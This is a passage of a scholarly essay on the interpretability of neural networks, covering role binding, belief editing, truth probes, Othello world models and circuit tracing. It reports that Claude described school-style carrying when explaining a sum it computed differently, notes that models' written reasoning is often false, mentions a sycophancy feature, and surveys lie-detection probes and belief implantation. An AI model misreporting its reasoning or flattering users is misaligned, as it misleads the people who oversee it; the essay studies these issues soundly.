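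Connectionists could reply that a belief is a set of features, such as John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. That works for one clause, but if John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set also fits a world in which John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. A feature for "John as lover of Mary" would remove the ambiguity, but then almost every possible clause would need its own feature, which means about 100 million features for 1,000 names and 100 verbs. John-as-subject and John-as-object would also be unrelated units that happen to have similar labels, so a network could easily have one without the other.

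Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network with both units every time. They objected that nothing about networks in general requires this, so the theory permits systematic minds without explaining them. I think this is a fair criticism of the theories of 1988, but it does not show that a particular trained network lacks the right structure. We can find that out only by examining the network.

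### Binding fillers to roles

Paul Smolensky replied that they had underestimated distributed representations. His technique, which he presented in 1987 as Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, describes it, splits a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. Each role and each filler has its own pattern of activity. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives the tensor product f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

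s = Σ f ⊗ r

Two numbers per pattern are enough for an example. Let "dog" be (2, 1) and "man" be (1, 2), and let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of bitten be (1, −1). The example leaves out the verb, which could have a role of its own.

| Step | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the biter | dog ⊗ biter = (2, 2, 1, 1) | man ⊗ biter = (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Bind the bitten | man ⊗ bitten = (1, −1, 2, −2) | dog ⊗ bitten = (2, −2, 1, −1) |
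| Add the two | (3, 1, 3, −1) | (3, −1, 3, 1) |

Adding the patterns for "dog" and "man" would give (3, 3) for both sentences, but the bound versions differ, and one can recover who did what from them. To find the biter in the first sentence, one splits the four numbers into the pairs (3, 1) and (3, −1), multiplies each pair entry by entry with the biter pattern, adds the two products from each pair, and halves each sum. This gives (2, 1), which is "dog". The same procedure with the bitten pattern gives (1, 2), which is "man".

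This answers part of the systematicity argument. "Dog" contributes the same pattern whether the dog bites or gets bitten, and any filler can take any role without new units. The code can also represent nested structures, because a role can itself be a binding. Its capacity is limited, though, because recovery is exact only if no role pattern is a combination of the others. When each role pattern has two numbers, only two roles can meet that condition. If the example had a third role, for the place of the bite, reading out the biter would return "dog" mixed with some of the place. Smolensky counted this gradual overloading as an advantage over codes with a fixed number of slots, which work perfectly until they are full and then accept nothing more.

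The four numbers alone do not determine which role is which. If later units treat (1, −1) as the biter, then (3, 1, 3, −1) means that a man bites a dog. As with the cell that computes AND or OR, the meaning depends on something beyond the state itself. The obvious candidate is how the rest of the network uses that state.

*Systematicity redux* puts the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to that language. In his reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) argued that the structure encoded in such vectors could not explain systematicity. The pattern for "dog" does not appear among the units that hold (3, 1, 3, −1), and he wanted the parts to be really present and to have effects. Aydede,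 in *Language of Thought*, argues that if these models do explain systematicity, they count as language-of-thought models, however they store the parts.

For someone inspecting a network, the classification matters less than whether the network uses the bindings. This makes Fodor's worry testable. If changing the filler of one role changes the network's outputs about that role but not about the others, the structure has effects, even though no single unit encodes it.

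Today's transformers keep separate activations for every token, so the state produced by "John loves Mary" contains a part that belongs to "Mary". But later layers mix information across tokens, so that part may also carry information about John.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Even if a network can represent a whole proposition while reading it, it might not store its beliefs separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks have no separate stored beliefs.

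"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" uses the term propositional modularity for the commonsense assumption that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and behavior. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, but common sense assumes there is a fact about which one led Clouseau to that conclusion.

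They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, was true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connection weights and five biases, the constants added to each hidden and output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more.

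The two networks differed throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the seventeenth proposition, whereas in a traditional memory model one could point to the item added for it. Every weight helped encode many propositions, so Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its belief that dogs have fur on a given occasion. They added that networks with this belief have nothing in common that can be described in terms of weights and units, and that from the connectionist's point of view they form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

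They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them. They left open whether it does. A year later, in answer to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich still restricted the claim to certain sorts of connectionist models.

Because the argument is conditional, some objections don't defeat it. Critics said that a toy network with four hidden units is no model of human memory, and that people can learn one fact at a time without retraining. Both points could be true without making the conditional false. The paper also offers a limited defense of the toy network. Network A was never trained on the proposition that cats have legs, but classified it as true, and it correctly classified the claim that cats have scales as false.

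However, comparing A with B shows little about what one extra belief adds, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout. A better test would start with the trained Network A and add the seventeenth proposition while changing as little else as possible.

Another objection is that the separate beliefs may exist at a higher level of description. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text, is a precedent. Versions that started with different random weights ended with different weights, but they grouped their hidden activations in much the same way, with vowels apart from consonants. Their similarity is therefore clear from a description of their activations but not from a list of their weights. The same could be true of all the networks that have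 learned that dogs have fur.

Such groupings are patterns of activity, but a belief persists when nobody is thinking about it. The stored belief could be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last, but they may not give Clouseau two separate states, only one of which caused his conclusion. That depends on whether one can interfere with one disposition and leave the other intact.

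Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* questions the argument that if a network has no separate part for each belief, there are no beliefs. Quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday view of objects, but we don't conclude that there are no tables or chairs. Similarly, a theory of networks could leave out beliefs without showing that there are none. I think this blocks the general conclusion, but someone who wants to remove one dangerous belief from a model still needs to know whether anything in the model corresponds to that belief alone.

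### Editing a single fact

Researchers can now run something close to the better test. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues located a fact in the language model GPT-J in 2022. The model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped producing "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the last layer, activations in a middle layer mattered most. After they changed the weights there, the model completed the sentence with "Rome" and also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

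It is doubtful that this edit replaced a belief. When given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The method also treated "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests it had found something about words instead of concepts. A successful edit also does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that editing a layer other than the one this kind of tracing picks out often worked as well or better.

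In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test of belief: whether a fact implanted in a model affects reasoning several steps away from it, survives direct challenges, and is classified by a probe like something the model learned normally. Prompting and local edits like Meng's did poorly. Training the model on many generated documents that treated the false fact as true often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

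These results give some support to both sides of the 1990 debate. Researchers can add a fact to a large model without ruining everything else it has learned, which fits common sense better than the example of Networks A and B does. But edits confined to one place in the model produced shallow beliefs, while broad retraining produced more convincing ones. So far, the evidence better supports the idea that beliefs can be changed fairly independently than the idea that they are stored in separate places.

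### A log of a model's attitudes

Researchers who study features mostly look for concepts. Chalmers calls this conceptual interpretability and distinguishes it from propositional interpretability, the search for attitudes to whole propositions. As a test of propositional interpretability, he proposes building a system that logs an AI system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself.

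A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes or the most significant ones, or letting a user search for attitudes of a certain kind. A better log would also record reasons, linking each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. That would answer the question about Clouseau. He expects the work to take decades, and rates four current methods as partial steps:

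| Method | What it can find | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | one fact at a time, chosen in advance | fragile; so far covers only belief or knowledge |
| Probes | concepts, or propositions chosen in advance | need examples whose truth is known; no obvious way to cover goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | an open-ended list of features | mostly concepts; no account of how they combine |
| Written reasoning | whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | often inaccurate or incomplete; works only for models that reason this way |

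Autoencoders come closest to the open-endedness that a log needs, since nobody has to choose the entries in advance. But not every feature is a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters its user. As Chalmers points out, a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may mark a trait of the model instead of something it is thinking about. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, so it needs no decoding, but the reasons stated in it are often false.

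A log of features would therefore be a rough log of thoughts. To improve it, researchers need to know which active concepts belong to the same thought.

### How language models keep facts apart

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave models short texts such as "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and found that the activations for a person and for that person's country carried matching tags. Each tag is a vector added to the activations and is largely independent of who or what it marks. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models answered that Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. The tags therefore had effects, as Fodor had required of constituents.

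In a later study that Chalmers discusses, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used the tags to decode whole propositions. One probe found names, another found countries, and a third compared tags to match names with countries. Using all three, they could decode, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the method also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In some cases where a hidden instruction or a biased expectation led the model to answer wrongly, the decoded propositions still matched the text.

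This is the best evidence so far that a language model represents propositions and not just a collection of concepts. However, the method is limited to a small closed world with a fixed list of names, countries, jobs and so on. A shared tag also shows only that things belong together. That is enough for Greg and Italy, because it is clear which one lives in the other. But a tag shared by "dog", "bites" and "man" would not answer the original question of who bites whom, because either could be the biter. Models can usually answer that question about a text in front of them, so they must keep track of roles somehow, perhaps partly through word order, but the tags alone do not explain how.

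Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger report in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that models find a bound item partly by its position in a list, but that this positional signal becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. The models then rely more on two other mechanisms. One uses the item's partner, so that "pie" leads to the person who loves pie, and the other points directly to the answer. They found this mixture in nine models and ten tasks. A monitor that read only the positional signal would work well on short texts but attach facts to the wrong people in long ones.

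The decoded propositions also don't show what a model believes. A model can read "Greg lives in Italy" without believing that Greg exists. It represents what is true according to the text, which is closer to supposing than to believing.

### A direction for truth

In McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model, each proposition had its own cell, and the cell's firing counted as asserting it. A truth probe is meant to find a single direction for all propositions, with activations lying further along it when a statement is true. If such a direction exists, the network represents what a statement says separately from whether it treats the statement as true.

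Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They recorded a model's activations on true and false statements about several topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They then trained a small classifier on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

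In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements. Probes that had done well on sentences like "Paris is in France" did badly on ones like "Paris is not in France". This weakens the case that the probes detect beliefs, since anyone who grasps a proposition should also grasp its denial.

A study by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, *Truth is Universal* (2024), offers an explanation. They found two relevant directions. Along the first, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. The second also separates true from false, but it flips for negated statements. Suppose that the first signal has strength 1 and the second has strength 2. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will use both, in that proportion, while a probe trained on both kinds will use only the first:

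| Statement | First signal | Second signal | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements scores well on them but gets every negated statement wrong. In this example, the second signal is positive whenever Paris appears with France and negative whenever it appears with Spain. The signal may track only whether two concepts go together, regardless of the sentence's meaning. A high score on affirmative statements therefore cannot show whether the model represents truth or just familiar pairs.

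Including negated statements in the training data helps. Using both directions, Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that separated true from false statements with about 94 per cent accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already pushed a model's activations along a truth direction, which made the model treat false statements as true. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect.

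The latest results are better but uneven. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more consistent, especially with negation. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones and on question answering. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad studied 16 models and found that they don't always represent truth and falsehood as opposites. The models also had a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, such as claims about invented things, which a probe with only two answers has to label as one or the other.

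### Truth, common opinion and belief

A method that needs no labels shows how much else could pass for truth. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It searches for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation behave like probabilities. If p is the score for the statement and q the score for its negation, the loss is

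(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term of the loss is zero if the two scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe for truth makes the loss zero, but so does a probe that gives 1 to whatever a person named Alice thinks and 0 to the opposite, provided that Alice has an opinion on everything and never contradicts herself. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this point in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they inserted a character's opinions into the texts, the method could find those opinions.

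In an example from Joshi and colleagues, every change in a set of texts alters both the sentiment and the topic, so no method can separate the two from those texts. Truth poses the same problem, because most true statements in a training set are also widely accepted and are the kind of thing an encyclopedia would print. Telling these properties apart requires statements that have some of them but not others, such as popular misconceptions.

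A probe for belief faces a further problem, because a belief can be false. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect truth probe should mark that statement as false, but a belief probe should mark it as believed. Researchers train most probes on labels for whether statements are true, so whenever the model is mistaken, the training rewards the wrong answer for a belief probe. Researchers can learn which of the two a probe detects by testing it on model errors that were not used in its training. If the probe marks the statement about Sydney as true, and the model also plans a visit to the Australian parliament around a flight to Sydney, the probe is following the model's belief rather than the facts.

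*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein, sets out four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. The first is accuracy, which means the state should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. The second is coherence. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.6 to "Paris is not in France" fails this condition, because the two should add up to 1. The third is uniformity, which requires the same representation of truth to work across subjects, rather than one direction for cities and another for chemistry. The fourth is use, which requires the state to guide what the model does.

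Accuracy in this sense allows for some false beliefs, as long as they are exceptions. If a state bore no relation to the facts, it would be hard to say what it was about. But the condition has a drawback for safety, because it makes a thoroughly misinformed model hard to recognise.

In the better models, current truth directions do fairly well on accuracy for simple facts and partly satisfy coherence and uniformity. The evidence on use is more limited, because Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed whether the model classified a statement as true, but a belief should also affect plans, advice and inferences on other subjects. The result also holds only for the conditions the researchers tested, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of refusal.

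Deciding what a model believes also requires looking at its behaviour. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, and no stable belief if its answer changes with the wording. Reading a single activation cannot settle which is the case, because that depends on what the model would do in other conversations.

An active feature for Paris, even a well-tested one, shows that the model is processing something to do with Paris, but not what it believes. If probes also show that the model binds Paris to France in the right roles, then it represents a proposition, though it may be reading that proposition without believing it. A truth direction that handles negation and unfamiliar subjects shows that the model sorts such statements by something close to truth. Calling the result a belief also requires evidence that it follows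 the model's own mistakes and guides its behaviour outside true-or-false questions. I think the evidence now makes "belief" a reasonable working description for plain facts in capable models. But a truth direction cannot show that each belief is a separate item in the network, that a monitor has found them all, or which propositions the model would want to be true.

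## What it takes to say that a model understands, or is understood

Understanding takes more than belief. A student who has memorised that Austin is the capital of Texas believes it, but may understand very little about Texas. In discussions of AI, the word "understanding" can apply to a model, which might understand geography or a board game, or to researchers, who understand the model if they can explain how it arrives at its answers.

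A model can understand something without people understanding the model, and the reverse is also possible. The engineers who design a pocket calculator understand it completely, but few people would say that the calculator understands arithmetic. A good doctor understands medicine, though nobody can explain how her brain does it. A discovery inside a language model may support one of these claims, both or neither, and each claim needs its own argument.

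### Concepts, facts and principles

Many philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from this view and distinguishes three grades of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages, and to pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can include tracking a situation as it changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

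The lowest grade of understanding is easy to reach. A feature qualifies if it responds to the right things, affects the output and can be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features can be wrong because training gives them functions that they can fail to perform. Harding and Yetman set similar conditions for representation, so at this level "understands" adds little to "represents".

For the highest grade, Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, with a penalty that favoured small weights, it got nearly all the new ones right.

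The researchers worked out the method. The network treats each number as an angle, with 113 steps to a full turn. Adding two numbers means making one turn after the other, and any sum past 113 automatically wraps round. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and each k is a separate circle on which numbers turn k times as fast. The real network combined five circles, but three are enough to show why it needs several. With k = 1, 2 and 40, the scores for 55 + 71 are:

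| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The slowest circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the circle with k = 2 barely separates 13 from 69. Only 13 scores well on all three circles. Since the formula works for any pair of numbers, the network no longer needs its memorised examples.

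This is strong evidence that the network learned a rule, because researchers can write the rule down and check the network against it. It is less clear that following the rule amounts to understanding. A clock also adds hours by turning, and nobody thinks it understands addition. Unlike the clock, the network learned its method from examples, but once training ends it can do only this one thing.

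### Keeping track of an Othello board

The best-studied case of a network that keeps track of a situation is one that learned Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one already on the board, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a disc's present colour can't be read directly from the list of moves. A second copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, had an illegal move as its top choice 5.17 per cent of the time, far more often than the first copy but far less often than an untrained network (93.29 per cent).

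Linear probes, which use a single direction for each answer, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe never got the error below about 25 per cent.

The need for a more powerful probe left open the objection, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, that the board was perhaps present in the network only in the way that jet streams are present in a climate model. The model produces jet streams, and a sophisticated enough program could pick them out from its numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them.

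Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. If a signal is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and a white disc gives the reverse, so no threshold on that signal can separate black from white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

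This weakens the comparison with jet streams, since a linear probe is too simple to work out the board by itself. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on an Othello network with one layer, so a readable board does not require a deep network.

The edits are better evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave a different answer for one square. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results just by adding a vector at each layer.

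The impossible boards are evidence that the edited state doesn't stand for the moves that usually follow certain transcripts. No transcript leads to an impossible board, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow one.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs vanish and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Directions found with one game's probes changed the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as directions found with that game's own probes. If a direction stood only for the legal moves in one game, it should not work so well under different rules.

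Chawla and colleagues call an internal representation a world model if it is enough to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. This requirement is weak on its own, since a copy of the list of moves would meet it. The edits therefore remain the better evidence.

### New boards and new tasks

Someone who understands Othello can also answer new questions about a position, such as who has more discs along the edge. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether knowledge of the board helps a network learn new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of labelled games, and looked at its predictions for other games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that learns in terms of boards should give those games the same label. It should also treat games with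 different boards differently.

A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other designs, learning Othello improved the score for treating the same board alike, but in all five it lowered the score for telling different boards apart.

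One reason seems to be that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

A similar gap appeared in physics. A transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. After further training to predict forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

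Vafa and colleagues did not write in reply to Beckmann and Queloz, but their results seriously challenge the claim that such networks understand the world behind their data. Networks that did better with random labels also did better at learning sensible properties, such as which colour has more discs. This weakens the objection that random labels are a strange thing to learn. The two sets of results are still compatible, because a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something else. The Othello network therefore has a model of the board that works for choosing moves, including on boards that were not in its training data, but the evidence that this knowledge carries over to other tasks is poor.

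Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of good mechanisms, shortcuts and memorised text, all running at once. In one study, researchers found a circuit that judged arguments by their logical form, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the sentences often overrode it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one about apples and institutions. Beckmann and Queloz still call the good mechanisms understanding, but they do not think we should therefore trust a model as we would a person who understands. They disagree with a sceptic mainly about whether one sound mechanism among many poor ones counts as understanding.

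### Texas, Austin and 36 + 59

Large language models give more direct evidence about linked facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million learned features replaced the neurons, and traced which features influenced which. The trace suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Arora and colleagues later repeated the experiment using neurons instead of learned features.

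They then tested this on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Suppressing the capital features did the reverse. In the most revealing test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

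This is good evidence that the model used one fact to reach another, although Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut running alongside the two steps. Two tables, one listing the state for each city and the other the capital for each state, would do the same job, so the result requires little of the model. Linking two facts is one part of understanding Texas, but the result doesn't show how many other facts connect to the same features.

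As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the findings, the model adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92, while others determine how the answer ends, including one that gives only the last digit, 5. The estimate and the last digit are enough to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

In presenting this research, Anthropic asked whether Claude's step-by-step explanations describe the steps it took. For this sum, they did not. When researchers asked how Claude got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

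The explanation describes a correct way to add, but the model didn't add that way. The two methods can fail on different sums. Forgetting to carry can produce 85 instead of 95, but it can't affect 32 + 43, which has nothing to carry. A bad estimate of size could make either answer wrong. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns of error because they can reveal which method a system uses.

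The mismatch means that researchers can't come to understand a model just by asking it. Claude may still understand addition, since people can recognise a face without being able to say how they do it.

### Testing the methods on a known chip

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they did not understand how models do most of what they do. Gaining that understanding is difficult partly because nobody has a complete and correct explanation of a language model to check partial explanations against.

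Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by studying a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse a brain. They could record every transistor without error and repeat any experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

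First they removed the transistors one at a time. Without certain transistors, Donkey Kong would not start, although the other two games still did. Those transistors performed small general operations that happened to matter for starting Donkey Kong but were not specific to it. A similar result in a brain might lead someone to announce the discovery of "Donkey Kong cells".

Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as a neuroscientist might look for cells tuned to light. They found some, but these transistors were only very indirectly connected with brightness, so their tuning was little help in working out what they did. The methods found real patterns but did not reveal the chip's organisation, which includes registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic.

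The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip so that any program could use the same parts, whereas training may give some parts of a network more specialised jobs. Interpretability researchers also have tests that Jonas and Kording did not try, such as replacing Texas with California. But with a language model, as with the chip, researchers can still make the mistake of naming a part after whatever its activity correlates with, or after whatever fails when it is missing.

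### How much the features explain

By the available measures, how well researchers understand a model varies greatly with the task. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The diagrams are based on a substitute model that does not reproduce the original exactly, so each one contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also copies, but does not explain, the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another.

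When a diagram lacks something, the reason is often unclear. In about half the poems they studied, the researchers found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before the model had begun the line that ended with it. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the researchers' dictionary may have lacked the feature.

On a single narrow task, the results can look far better. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for matching verbs to subjects were almost perfectly faithful, but faithfulness is a ratio of averages:

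faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and m(nothing) is its value when no part works normally.

Because faithfulness is computed from an average, a circuit can score perfectly and still make mistakes. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 in each of two sentences, and the preference is 0 when nothing is working normally. If the circuit alone gives preferences of 9 and −1, its average is also 4 and its faithfulness is a perfect 1, although it chooses the wrong verb in the second sentence. The measure also compares only two verbs, so it would not show whether the circuit had made a third word more likely than either.

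Similarly, a neuron's label can do well in a balanced test and still be a poor guide to ordinary text. Suppose that the 95 per cent accuracy of the neuron descriptions in the study by Tigges and colleagues holds for active and inactive passages alike, and that a neuron is active in one passage out of every 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the description would match 95 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 inactive ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it matched would activate the neuron.

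Joshi and colleagues add that this kind of test shows only that a description predicts when a feature is active. It does not show what the feature does.

These results cannot give a single figure for how much of a model researchers understand. A quarter of prompts, 200 neurons and 95 per cent accuracy measure different things, each narrower than how the model works.

### What a readable label proves

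When a researcher labels a unit "Texas", it is premature to conclude that the model understands something about Texas because it has a unit for it, or that the researcher understands something about the model because the label is in plain English. Both conclusions come easily to anyone who accepts the second premise of 1943, that a unit's content is what makes it fire.

Theorem I gives the exact condition under which each cell fires in a McCulloch-Pitts net without loops. Someone who knows all these conditions understands the net in the sense that they can predict everything it will do. McCulloch and Pitts also took the conditions to be the net's ideas, so they seemed to explain both the mechanism and the mind.

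The labels in a language model are not such a list, because they are approximate, they cover only some of the activity, and most describe what activates a unit rather than what the rest of the network does with it. The 1943 premise encourages the same mistake here, whether or not researchers inherited it.

Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations". If a label is only a working hypothesis, researchers can correct a bad one by changing the unit, predicting the effect and trying new inputs.

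The chip experiment shows that changing a unit is not enough by itself to establish what the unit does. Jonas and Kording removed transistors, and the result still suggested the false label that some transistors served only *Donkey Kong*. Testing a new input, such as a fourth game, would have exposed the error, because a transistor that really served only *Donkey Kong* could be removed without stopping any other game. Testing more programs makes a wrong label harder to keep.

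The Texas experiment is a better example of repair. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few explanations predict that it will say "Sacramento" instead. That answer supports both the label and the claim that the model links the two facts. However, some swaps needed a stronger push, particularly when the replacement was not an American state. Researchers choose how hard to push, and the harder they push, the less the result reveals about what the model does without intervention.

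An explanation can pass these tests and still be incomplete, as happened with the Othello network. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It probably has a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game changed its moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. Someone relying on the edits alone would have concluded that the board explained the network's moves throughout the game.

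Intervening on a model and testing it on new inputs can therefore show that a label is right about one mechanism, and that the model uses a piece of knowledge in a particular way, but these tests cannot rule out other mechanisms that lead to the same output. This limit matters most to a safety inspector, who usually wants to know that a model has no other way of producing a harmful answer, including on the three-quarters of prompts for which the diagrams gave no satisfying insight.

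## Goals: feedback, represented targets and attributed purposes

Someone who can trace how a model reaches its answers may still not know what its goal is, partly because the word "goal" is ambiguous. People say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, a torpedo has the goal of hitting a ship, and a chatbot has the goal of pleasing its user. These claims can mean different things, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

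### Three senses of having a goal

A system can have a set point built into its structure, so that it returns to a certain state when something disturbs it. A simple thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit at 20 degrees. That temperature follows from where the contact is and how the metals expand, and no part of the thermostat stands for it.

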